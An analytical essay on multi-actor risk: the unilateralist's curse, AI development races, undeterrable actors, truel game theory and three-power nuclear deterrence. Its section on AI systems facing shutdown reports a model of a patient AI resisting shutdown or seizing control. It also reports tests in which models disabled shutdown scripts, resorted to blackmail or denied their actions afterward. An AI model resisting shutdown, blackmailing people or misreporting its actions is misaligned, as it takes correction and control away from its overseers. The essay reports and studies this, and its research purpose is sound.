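Much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that in most areas the benefits of unilateral action far outweigh its harms, though it treats weapons technology as an exception. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them.

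They reply that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than failed ones, and that a vote open to outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also note that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. If so, the curse could have done good overall by countering that deference, but it would still do harm wherever the deference has gone.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often already deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where there is no later check. Catastrophic weapons can fit all three descriptions, so the general case for mavericks gives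 little reason to worry less about them.

Requiring everyone's consent reverses the problem, because the most pessimistic actor then decides. If an act has a true value of +1 and any of ten actors can veto it, someone wrongly blocks it 82 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some of those vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about what is best. A veto rule that prevents a rash attack by one government could also keep governments from responding to a real danger.

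### When each actor also wants to win

So far we have assumed that the actors care only about the common good. If each also wants to be first, adding actors can raise the risk by making everyone less careful, even though nobody wants a disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

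Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n for n teams. The expected gain equals the added risk when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers these chances to 0 and 60 percent.

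The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with enmity set to 0.5. At µ = 1, dropping all safety measures helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible skill to the highest. At µ = 5, skill matters five times as much.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
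| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams do no harm when nobody knows any team's capability and µ is at least e × n, because cutting corners then gains a team too little to be worth the risk. They reduce the risk of disaster when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then cut corners, and the winner is weak only if every team is. With five teams at µ = 5, each has a 60 percent chance of being weak enough to cut corners, but the chance that all five are is only 8 percent.

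This result depends on the losers being harmless. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of a later journal article, models a race between two sides in which the loser's carelessness can also contribute to a disaster. The risk grew as the loser's safety counted for more, partly because losers tend to be the ones who cut corners. So if the weak teams' systems can also cause a catastrophe, five teams may well be worse than two even where skill matters most.

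Emery and colleagues also questioned the finding that knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with even the slightest lead is certain to win, so teams that discover they are close have a strong incentive to cut corners. Emery and colleagues found that when luck plays a substantial part, public knowledge of capabilities often makes the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

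In most newer models, more competitors make a race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn show that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety toward speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all race, even though each expects that reaching AGI will do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm would suffer anyway from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

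*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative chances of catastrophe of 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. Gan fitted the model to the 75 percent figure, which came from a published scenario, so the direction of the change is more informative than the levels. These figures assume that adding labs doesn't change the industry-wide danger at a given speed, so the increase comes entirely from labs going faster. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

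Experiments on such races are rare. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Unsafe choices carried a risk of a setback at the end, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had expected people to play safer at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. An exploratory analysis of 338 participants suggested that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had, and when they were falling behind. Each race had only two players, so the experiment could not test the effect of numbers directly. But a race usually has one leader, so most players in a larger race would be behind.

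## How likely is it that at least one capable actor cannot be deterred?

Deterrence depends on the attacker's calculation. Suppose an actor would gain G from an attack, would lose L if punished, and believes punishment will follow with probability q. It has reason to hold back if q × L is greater than G. For example, if G is 10 and L is 100, the threat works as long as the actor puts the chance of punishment above 10 percent.

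The threat fails if the actor values destruction itself, because G is then enormous and the actor may even welcome retaliation. It also fails if the actor has nothing left to lose, which makes L zero, or if nobody can find or reach the actor, which makes q zero. An actor that thinks the threat is a bluff may attack even if retaliation is certain. Few actors value destruction itself, but an ordinary government can go from having a great deal to lose to having almost nothing to lose within a year.

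If each actor independently has a 1 percent chance of being undeterrable, the chance that at least one of nine is undeterrable is about 9 percent. With 69 actors, it is about 50 percent. The 1 percent is an illustration, and the true figure presumably differs greatly between governments, cults and machines.

### People who want destruction

Bostrom uses "apocalyptic residual" to mean the few actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He argues that such actors exist because any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. Among enough people, some will therefore want to. He adds that this becomes especially plausible after a first attack, because everyone would then have the idea.

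The number of such people needed to devastate civilization depends on the weapon. Bostrom compares two scenarios involving the five-person team described earlier. In "moderately easy nukes", the team builds one small bomb, and most cities would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", it makes the pathogen instead, and one successful team is enough to devastate civilization. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years in that scenario.

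Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, accept that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people must want to exterminate humanity. But they point out that doing so is much harder for one person than for a group, whose members must all share the motive. If one person in a million were willing and teams of five formed at random, the chance that all five members of a team were willing would be one in 10^30. Real groups don't form at random, since ideologies spread by bringing like-minded people together.

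But few ideologies could unite a group around ending the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider three plausible: the belief that a corrupt world must perish to make room for a better one, the belief that nature needs to be rid of humanity, and an extreme form of negative utilitarianism. Negative utilitarians hold that morality is about reducing suffering, and killing everyone would end human suffering. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted this extreme form.

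The usual example of a group with such aims is Aum Shinrikyo. After failing to win seats in Japan's parliament, the cult turned to violence and sought nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and even a device for causing earthquakes. On March 20, 1995, its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe the cult's attacks as attempts to set off an apocalyptic war. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members in and out of prison, concluded instead that they expected to survive an apocalypse that others would cause, and to hold power in Japan afterward. If he is right, Aum Shinrikyo may not have been omnicidal, but it would still have been dangerous with a nuclear weapon.

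Al-Qaeda wanted such weapons too, but its aims were political. Torres (2016) argues in *Who would destroy the world?* that most terrorists would not deliberately end civilization, because their goals require survivors. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland, and the Islamic State could not have ruled the Middle East, if they had killed everyone. By the same reasoning, al-Qaeda's search for weapons is evidence that it was willing to kill a great many people, but not that it wanted to kill everyone.

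This weakens Bostrom's comparison between the two scenarios a little. A group like al-Qaeda might well use a small nuclear bomb but has good reason not to release a pathogen that would also kill its own supporters. The pathogen needs only one willing team, but fewer teams would be willing to use it. (A group could also misjudge how far its pathogen would spread.)

### From the number of holders to a survival time

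Sotos's formula, given earlier, puts civilization's median survival time at about 0.7/(E × P) years, where E is the number of holders and P is each holder's yearly chance of using the weapon. But few people would accept a policy because it gave civilization an even chance of surviving that long. The accumulated risk reaches 5 percent in about one-fourteenth of the median time, and 1 percent in about one-seventieth.

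With 10,000 holders and a P of one in ten million, the median is about 690 years, but the risk reaches 1 percent after only ten years and 5 percent after 51. Sotos suggests comparing the time to 1 percent with the time needed to develop a defense, and notes that the common cold still has no vaccine.

E includes only people who can obtain the weapon and deliver it on a civilization-ending scale. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the basic designs are fairly well known. A median of 1,000 years requires a P of at most 0.035 percent per holder if there are two holders, and about one in 14 million if there are 10,000.

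In Sotos's most worrying scenario, hospitals around the world employ a million people who write genetic programs for individual cancer patients and deliver them in viruses. If these workers could make the viruses highly contagious, keeping the risk below 1 percent for ten years would require a P below one in a billion, which Sotos doubts human nature allows.

P covers every reason for using the weapon, including incompetence, so a high P doesn't imply that many holders are malicious. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that somebody presses one within a decade is 99 percent. Threats of punishment would do little to prevent this, because nobody in the example means to press a button.

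Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, object that Sotos's main model keeps E, the number of holders, constant, although dangerous tools get cheaper and reach more people. They instead let the number of holders grow exponentially, doubling about every two years. In their example, each holder has a P of one in 100,000, and the accumulated risk rises from 1.4 percent to 98.7 percent in ten years. They call this period a "dangerous decade" and suggest it could begin as early as the 2020s.

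A decade is too short, even on their own assumptions. Their formula treats everyone who holds the weapon at the end as having held it from the beginning, and the growth rate they plot is faster than a doubling every two years. If the number of holders doubles every two years and each holder is counted only from the year they appear, the same rise takes about 16 and a half years. Their more general point, that exponential growth in E makes the exact value of P matter surprisingly little, still holds. If every holder were a tenth as dangerous, the catastrophe would come less than seven years later. But this requires the number of capable people to keep doubling, and cheaper equipment alone may not be enough for that.

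Long survival also doesn't mean that a population avoids catastrophe. Sotos cites an earlier model by Cooper in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half of everyone. Without attacks, the population would grow by 2 percent a year. With them, it takes 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000 people, which Cooper counts as extinction. But ten billion people would start about 1,000 attacks a year, so the first would come within hours and would far exceed the 15 percent threshold for a catastrophe. The population would then shrink to a few hundred thousand people, where attacks would be rare enough for births to replace the dead.

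### Does the skill ever meet the intent?

These models assume that the holders are a random sample of people, or at least that they all have the same P. Real holders have usually spent years in training, which may select against people who want to kill everyone. It could also attract a few who want the training for that purpose.

This selection can have a large effect on the risk. Suppose one person in a million would end civilization if they could. Sotos used about 180,000 experienced authors on genetic techniques as a stand-in for E. If they were a random sample of humanity, the chance that at least one of them would end civilization would be about 16 percent. If training makes such people ten times rarer, the chance falls to about 2 percent, and if they are ten times more common because they seek the training out, it rises to 83 percent. Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth,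 so we can't tell how many experts are dangerous just by counting experts.

A person with both skill and intent may still fail. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambition of such groups has vastly exceeded their capability, and that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. They think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that a small group could plausibly make and use on a sufficient scale. Traditional microbiology probably could not overcome the natural limits on how far a lethal disease spreads. However, they are assessing the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilization, and killing 15 percent of the world's people is presumably easier.

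They were less confident about the future, because new tools reduce the training that biological work requires. By 2017, researchers at the University of Alberta, backed by a small biotechnology company, had synthesized horsepox, a harmless relative of smallpox. Teams of high school students now enter competitions with work that only advanced laboratories could once do. AI models that give expert advice could reduce the training needed even further. How much this matters depends on which steps the models make easier.

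Suppose an attack takes five steps and a group has a 10 percent chance of completing each. The group then succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. An assistant that doubles the chance at every step makes success 32 times as likely, or about one in 3,100. An assistant that makes only one step certain makes success ten times as likely. If one of the steps is growing a culture and the group has no chance of doing it, even perfect advice about the other four does not help. We can therefore infer little about the total risk from a model's score on biology questions unless someone also measures how often people fail at the laboratory work.

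People who aren't independently capable of causing a catastrophe may still make capable actors more dangerous by sabotaging the defenses against it. Kallenborn and Ackerman call such a person an "existential spoiler". A bomb at a summit or one sympathizer on an important project might be enough, but the timing has to be right, because governments can usually hold another summit.

### Leaders who lose everything if they lose the war

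A government can become impossible to deter even if no one in it wants destruction. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) describe citizens who know much less than their leader about whether a war was a good idea, so they have to judge the leader by the result. The threat of removal after a defeat discourages reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, the same threat gives the leader a reason to "gamble for resurrection" by fighting on, because stopping means certain removal while continuing leaves some chance of victory.

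Suppose a leader who is losing a war can accept a settlement worth −20 to the country. The leader would then lose power and go to prison, which is worth −10 to the leader personally. Fighting on has a 10 percent chance of victory, worth 0 to both, and a 90 percent chance of a disaster worth −100 to the country, after which the leader also goes to prison. Fighting on is therefore worth −90 to the country and −9 to the leader. The leader continues the war because −9 is slightly better than the −10 from settling, even though settling would be much better for the country.

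Threatening this leader with a bigger disaster has no effect, because the leader's own loss is already as large as it can get. A milder penalty for settling makes fighting on less attractive. If the leader can settle and retire abroad with a personal loss of 4, fighting on is worthwhile only if the chance of victory is above 60 percent.

Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, tested the idea by comparing democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to be exiled, imprisoned or killed, as well as lose power, after even a moderate defeat. A disastrous defeat was likely to bring them the same punishment, so they had the least reason to accept a moderate one. Wars that such regimes were losing lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides than other wars. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, extended the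 argument from ending wars to entering them. In their model, leaders concede more for peace when losing office would hurt them less, and the model correctly predicted which kinds of nondemocratic regime got involved in wars.

Leaders also seem to fight longer when they are responsible for their country's involvement in the war. *Solving the Decider's Dilemma* (Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) compared 271 cases of a country at war between 1849 and 2003. After two years, about 25 percent of the wars were still going where the leader was responsible for the country's involvement, compared with about 15 percent for other leaders. This is a raw comparison, and the two groups may have fought different kinds of war. The study also found that wars that a country was losing ended sooner when its leader replaced the foreign minister, who could take the blame.

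All this evidence is about prolonging wars, and almost none of those wars involved nuclear weapons. Ordering a nuclear strike to avoid prison is a much bigger step than continuing a failing offensive, and officers who don't share the leader's fate might refuse. Still, the evidence suggests that leaders who can't be deterred are often in that position only temporarily. If each nuclear state's leader were in it 2 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of nine was in it at any given moment would be about 17 percent. With 50 nuclear states, it would be 64 percent. The 2 percent is again an assumption, but knowing which governments are reasonable today would help little in estimating it, since any of them might be losing a war in ten years.

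### AI systems that face shutdown

An AI system due for replacement could be in much the same position as the losing leader. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system with a strong goal of preserving itself might act urgently against humans if it learned that a new version would replace it, even if it wasn't sure its plan would work. Operators usually threaten a misbehaving system with shutdown or retraining, but these threats don't deter a system that expects both anyway.

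*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals conflict with its operators' goals. The system values rewards in the next period at γ times their value now, so a γ close to 1 means that it is very patient. In the model, the system gains by seizing control if γ is above a certain threshold.

Suppose, for example, that a system with discount factor γ earns 1 unit of reward per period and will shut down after the current one. If it resists, it gives up the current unit but has a chance s of running forever, which is worth γ/(1 − γ). Resisting has the higher expected reward if γ is above 1/(1 + s). This threshold is about 0.91 with a 10 percent chance of success and about 0.99 with a 1 percent chance. A patient enough system would therefore resist even when success is very unlikely, since if it fails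 it loses only the one unit it would have earned by obeying.

Tests have produced behavior of this kind, though with far lower stakes. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model rewrote or disabled a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow the shutdown. When it was explicitly told to allow it, o3 still rewrote or disabled the script in 7 of 100 runs. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time under identical conditions. At o3's rate of 7 in 100, the chance that it would resist at least one of 50 such shutdowns is 97 percent.

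In another test covered by the review, a model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down later that day. When the researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful options, most of the models tested resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar. Telling the models not to do this made it less common but didn't stop it. The researchers stressed that the scenarios were artificial and that they had not seen the same behavior in real use. In a separate test, OpenAI's o1 faced possible replacement. When researchers later asked what it had done, it denied acting or gave a different explanation 99 percent of the time.

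Those models are old, and the tests varied so much that comparing them is difficult. *SurvAIval* (2026) uses a single definition of self-preservation, which covers any attempt by a system to block, postpone or undo a shutdown, a replacement, a new restriction or a round of retraining, whatever its motive. This avoids having to decide whether a model "wants" to survive, which seems sensible because a shutdown script is broken either way. *SurvAIval* notes that earlier tests left out either real actions or a user who interacts with the system, and concludes that clearer instructions reduce self-preservation only partly at best. These findings don't show that a system is independently capable, since editing a script is much easier than causing a catastrophe, but they do give some reason to doubt that every capable system would accept shutdown.

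The work on leaders suggests making the loss less severe, for example by promising to store a retired model instead of deleting it. That might help with a system whose only goal is its own survival, but it would not help with one that has a goal in the outside world, because that goal would fail whether the model was stored or deleted.

Patience can also make an AI system safer. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a misaligned and acquisitive superintelligence chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. Even if the humans cannot escape, a sufficiently patient system avoids ruining them because it gains more from what they will produce later. In the confrontation model, by contrast, humans matter mainly because they can end the system's future. The patient system holds back only as long as human work is valuable to it. If several such systems compete,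 each has a further reason to steal less when its victims can leave for a rival.

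## What do duels among three or more people show about striking first?

An actor that fears retaliation may still attack if it expects someone else to attack first. Schelling's two gunmen had this reason to draw. Adding a third gunman gives each of them a reason to wait, because the other two may shoot each other, and whoever shoots one rival still has to face the other. The economist Martin Shubik named this three-person duel the "truel" in the 1960s, though it had appeared in puzzle books since the 1930s.

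The outcome depends heavily on the rules. Players may fire in a fixed order, in random order or all at once. They may have one bullet each or an unlimited supply, and some versions let them pass by firing into the air. Their goals matter too. In some versions only the last survivor wins anything, while in others several players can survive and be fairly content.

### Why the weakest player can do best

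*When Lanchester met Richardson* (MacKay, 2018) gives an example in which players A, B and C hit their targets 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5 of the time. Chance decides who fires each shot, and the game continues until one player is left. Each player does best to aim at the stronger of the two rivals, because a hit leaves the weaker one for the final duel. So A aims at B, while B and C aim at A.

B and C have hit rates that add up to 1, and A has a hit rate of 4/5, so A dies first with probability 1/(1 + 4/5) = 5/9 and B dies first with probability 4/9. C always reaches the final duel, because nobody aims at C. In a duel with random turns, a player's chance of winning is that player's hit rate divided by the sum of the two hit rates. The chances of surviving are therefore:

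- A: 4/9 × 2/3 = 8/27
- B: 5/9 × 3/5 = 9/27
- C: 5/9 × 2/5 + 4/9 × 1/3 = 10/27

If everyone picked targets at random instead, the chances would be 12/27 for A, 9/27 for B and 6/27 for C, in proportion to their accuracy. Deliberate aiming lowers the chance of the strongest player, A, by 4/27 and raises that of the weakest, C, by the same amount.

The weakest player loses this advantage if it is too weak. If C hits only 1/5 of the time, the chances become 40 percent for A, 37.5 percent for B and 22.5 percent for C. A does better than C whenever C's hit rate is below about 41 percent of A's. Amengual and Toral found in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* that the strongest player is the favorite over the largest range of hit rates. If A never misses and the other two hit rates are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, A is the favorite about 52 percent of the time, C 28 percent and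 B 19 percent.

Strength becomes a greater handicap with more players. Amengual and Toral simulated games with up to 50 players in which each player aimed at their strongest rival. The best hit rate was about 45 percent with four players and fell toward zero as the number of players grew.

With a fixed firing order and the option to pass, the weakest player can do even better by firing into the ground until one of the others is dead, then taking the first shot at the survivor. Using the same hit rates as MacKay's example, Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* gives C a 48 percent chance of winning this way, compared with 33 percent for A and 19 percent for B. Kilgour's *The simultaneous truel* (1971) found that the worst shot also often has the best chance when everyone fires at once.

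Ferguson also let the players choose their accuracy, one after another, before a random-order truel. The first player chooses 50 percent, the second chooses 100 percent, and the third chooses slightly less than 50 percent. The third player wins most often, about 42 percent of the time. An actor in the third player's position would limit its own strength even if gaining more required no resources.

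But there are exceptions even with a fixed order. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own) where the strongest player is the most likely to survive. The two stronger players pass, which forces the weakest to shoot at someone, because the game ends with nothing for anyone if all three pass in a row. This works only if both stronger players act before the weakest. The usual equilibrium, in which the two stronger players shoot at each other, also exists.

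The weakest player's advantage can also disappear when the players are armies rather than gunmen. In a model by MacKay, Kress and Lin, three armies wear each other down, and each decides how to divide its fire. If each tries to maximize its final strength relative to the others, all three are annihilated unless one is strong enough to beat the other two together. The weakest benefits only if each army tries to reduce its current losses, because the other two then concentrate their fire on each other.

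### Why pacts break down

A and B in MacKay's example could both improve their chances by agreeing to kill C first. C would still aim at A. The table shows what happens if A and B each keep the pact by aiming at C or break it by aiming at the other.

| | B keeps the pact | B breaks the pact |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the pact | A 44%, B 47% | A 25%, B 52% |
| A breaks the pact | A 49%, B 28% | A 30%, B 33% |

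The two do better if both keep the pact than if both break it. But whatever the other does, each gains about five percentage points by breaking it, so the pact collapses unless something enforces it. *The Truel*, a 1997 article by the game theorists D. Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams, lists the fragility of pacts among the few findings that hold under most changes to the rules. According to *Truel in the Sun* (2020), which describes the article, another of these findings is that being the best marksman is a weakness.

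### Two fight, three hold fire, four fight

To isolate the effect of the number of players, suppose all of them are perfect shots. They fire in turn, may pass and have unlimited bullets. Each cares first about surviving and then about having as few living rivals as possible.

Two players fight. Whoever has the first turn shoots, because this removes the only rival and the only danger.

In a duel among three players, no one shoots. If A shoots B, only A and C are left, and C shoots A on the next turn. Knowing this, A passes, and the others pass for the same reason.

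With four players, the first one shoots another. The remaining three hold their fire, so the shooter survives with one fewer rival. Adding a fourth player to a peaceful group of three therefore leads to a killing, even though the players' weapons and goals are unchanged.

With five players, the result depends on how they choose targets. Suppose they choose at random. If A shoots someone, four players remain and the next one will shoot one of the other three, so A has a one-in-three chance of dying. Since A's first priority is to survive, A passes. With six players, killing one leaves five who won't shoot each other, so the first player shoots. The pattern continues for larger groups. Players fight until one is dead if their number is even, and hold fire if it is odd.

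The pattern breaks if everyone knows that the next player will spare whoever fired last. In a group of five, A can then safely shoot another player, because the next player will shoot someone else and leave three who won't shoot. The computer scientist Donald Knuth argued in a 1973 paper that passing is the best strategy for everyone only when there are exactly three players. Chow (1996), in *Archive discussion*, found the argument unsatisfactory and reported that Knuth agreed the paper was seriously flawed. Chow blamed much of the confusion about truels on the assumption that each player has exactly one optimal strategy.

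The result for two players also depends on each wanting to be the only survivor. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) quotes another remark by Knuth, that a player who passes gives an opponent who cares only about survival no reason to shoot. Two such players could both keep passing, though either would still shoot if it expected the other to.

Imperfect aim matters even more, because a target that survives a miss can shoot back, much like a country with a second-strike capability. If two players each hit a fraction h of the time, the one who shoots first wins the duel with probability 1/(2 − h), which is 1 with perfect aim and 2/3 at h = 0.5. In the second case, if both would return fire and each values living alongside the other at more than two-thirds of the value of living alone, neither gains by starting.

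Three players may also fight when their aim is imperfect. If each shot hits with probability h = 0.5, a player who kills one rival still wins the following duel a third of the time, even though the other rival fires first. A player who puts little value on peace might take that chance. So even in this simple game, the number of players has no fixed effect on whether they fight.

### When the end is in sight

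Three players who never miss will hold their fire only if there is always another turn. Kilgour and Brams found that when each player has one bullet and they shoot in a fixed order, the first should fire into the air. The first player is then out of bullets and no longer a threat, so the second shoots the third and two survive. Unlimited ammunition can make the players more peaceful, because nobody can plan to take the last shot.

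*Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) proved that someone always shoots in equilibrium if everyone knows how many rounds there will be. Its players are perfect shots who want first to survive and then to have few rivals, and who dislike one rival more than the other. Nobody can punish the last shot of the last round, so it is safe to take. The other players foresee this and have reason to fire earlier.

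The details can be arbitrary. Kilgour and Brams, in *Backward Induction is not Robust*, used truels to show that the outcome can depend on whether the number of rounds is odd or even, and on uncertainty about when the game will end. In one case that Bossert and colleagues describe, where players fire in turn and each most dislikes the one who fires next, the first player is the only survivor if the number of rounds is odd and the third is if it is even. (This applies to games of at least two rounds.)

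These results assume that players can't make binding agreements. Cooperative game theory assumes they can, and is used to find outcomes that no group of players would reject. In the version shown here, the α-core, a group rejects an outcome if its members can guarantee themselves something better whatever the other players do.

| Truel | Survivors without binding agreements | Survivors with binding agreements |
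|---|---|---|
| In turn, one round | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| In turn, several rounds | 1 | 1, or no stable outcome |
| All at once, one round | 0 or 1 | 1 or 3 |
| All at once, several rounds | 0 | 1 or 3 |

An agreement can keep all the players alive only if they fire simultaneously. If they fire in turn, the first two can agree that the first will shoot the third, who never gets to respond. With simultaneous fire, the third can shoot one attacker while dying, so the two can't guarantee that both will survive. The victim's ability to hit back makes peace easier to keep, as it does when aim is imperfect.

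Bossert and colleagues think either approach can give reasonable predictions, depending on the circumstances. If three players fire at once without communicating, they may fail to coordinate on the equilibrium in which each shoots a different rival. If they can communicate, holding fire is plausible even when nobody can enforce the agreement. In a game of several rounds, a player who breaks the agreement by killing one rival then faces a duel with the other, in which both die.

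Real people may not reason this far ahead. In *King of the Hill*, Dufwenberg and Van Essen (2016) tested a related game based on a puzzle about hungry lions in a line. The first lion may eat a sleeping lamb, but if it does, it becomes a sleeping lamb that the next lion may eat. Every lion would rather go hungry than be eaten. A single lion eats, but with two lions, the first holds back because the second would eat it. With three, the first eats because the second will hold back. The outcome alternates with the number of lions, as it does with the number of perfect marksmen, but here odd numbers lead to an attack.

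In a laboratory version of the game, a hilltop that students could seize replaced the lamb. When students moved one at a time, 87 percent chose the predicted plan in the two-player game, but only 24 percent did so with three players and 19 percent with four. Practice on the two-player game raised the last two figures to 59 and 43 percent. Most of those who departed from the prediction were cautious and attacked only when nobody was left to attack them. Although the groups had only about 20 students each and the students played for just eight dollars, the results give some reason to doubt that real actors would attack just because an added player had changed the number of players from odd to even.

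### The United States, Russia and China

Deaile's *The Problem with Three* proposes the truel as a model of nuclear deterrence among the United States, Russia and China. In this version, Mr. Black hits a third of his targets, Mr. Gray is more accurate and Mr. White never misses. They fire in that order. Mr. Black fires into the air, Mr. Gray shoots at Mr. White, and Mr. Black then gets another turn. If Mr. Gray hits two-thirds of the time, Mr. Black has a 40 percent chance of surviving, Mr. Gray 38 percent and Mr. White 22 percent. Mr. Black's chance would be 31 percent if he started by shooting at Mr. White.

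Deaile compares China to Mr. Black because its weapons are less accurate than American ones and its policy of never using nuclear weapons first resembles firing into the air. This leaves Russia and the United States in something close to a duel. Deaile concludes that the United States should have accurate, fast-reacting forces, because the quickest and most accurate gunfighter deters the others from drawing.

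The truel suggests nearly the opposite, because Mr. White, the most accurate gunfighter, is Mr. Gray's first target and the least likely of the three to survive. Deaile acknowledges that players in the original game try to eliminate their opponents, whereas deterrence is meant to keep anyone from shooting. But that difference removes most of the model's support for the advice. A quick draw also gives a nervous rival more reason to shoot early, as Schelling explained for two gunmen.

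The comparison with China is also loose. Mr. Black passes so that he can shoot first at whoever survives. If China kept its no-first-use promise, it would not use nuclear weapons against the winner of a Russian-American war unless the winner had used them against China first.

The version with perfect marksmen looks more relevant because its players care about survival and, when there are three of them, hold their fire. They do so because the third player will kill whoever shoots first. This reasoning would deter Russia from attacking the United States only if Russia expected China to attack it afterward, which seems a much weaker deterrent than retaliation by American submarines. Unlike a dead player in the truel, a nuclear power with surviving forces can retaliate. If all three powers have such forces (which may be hard to maintain against two rivals at once), the third doesn't need to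 punish an attack on another.

The history of nuclear weapons doesn't fit the alternating pattern either. There were two nuclear states after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and four after France tested its first in 1960, and no nuclear attack followed in either case. Taken literally, the pattern also implies that nine nuclear states are safe, ten would go to war and eleven would be safe again.

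Real powers also suffer from wars between others. In Ferguson's example, the weakest player wins 48 percent of the time by letting the stronger two fight. If their fight had an even chance of killing the bystander, for example through fallout or famine, the weakest player's chance of winning would fall to 24 percent. The four perfect marksmen would stop shooting if each shot endangered the shooter at all, because they rank survival first. A weak country with destructive neighbors therefore has more reason to prevent a war between them than to wait for one.

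Alliances and the option of staying out also change the game. *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence* (Astorino-Courtois, 2021), a report for US Strategic Command, argues that a third major power changes the structure of deterrence as well as the number of players. If China threatened Taiwan, for example, Russia might have no part in the conflict, watch for an opportunity, or be in a simultaneous but separate dispute with the United States. Planning for a three-way fight in every case could make the United States respond too aggressively and provoke the escalation it wanted to avoid. In a truel, all three players are in the fight from the start, so the model can't represent this mistake.

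The model in *Double deterrence* (Zagare, 2023) is closer to a real crisis. One challenger may demand something from a defender, who can comply or refuse. If the defender refuses, the challenger can back down or press on, and a second challenger then decides whether to join in. No player has to die, and the players can prefer the status quo to any war.

Suppose the first challenger will press on only with help, and the defender would rather give in than fight. If the second challenger is known to be reluctant, the defender can safely refuse, because the first challenger will back down. Expecting this, the first challenger makes no demand. If the second challenger is an opportunist, refusing would mean a war against both, so the defender gives in. Deterrence fails because the second challenger is willing to join, even though it hasn't yet acted. But if the defender would rather fight both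 challengers than give in, the first challenger makes no demand in either case, because it prefers the status quo to that war.

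## Can deterrence that works between two powers work among many?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to keep an arsenal about as large as the other's. Andrew Krepinevich of the Hudson Institute argues that three powers can't each match the other two combined. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. If they and China each deployed that many, the United States would need 3,100 to match Russia and China combined. Russia and China would then each face 4,650 warheads and have the same reason to build more.

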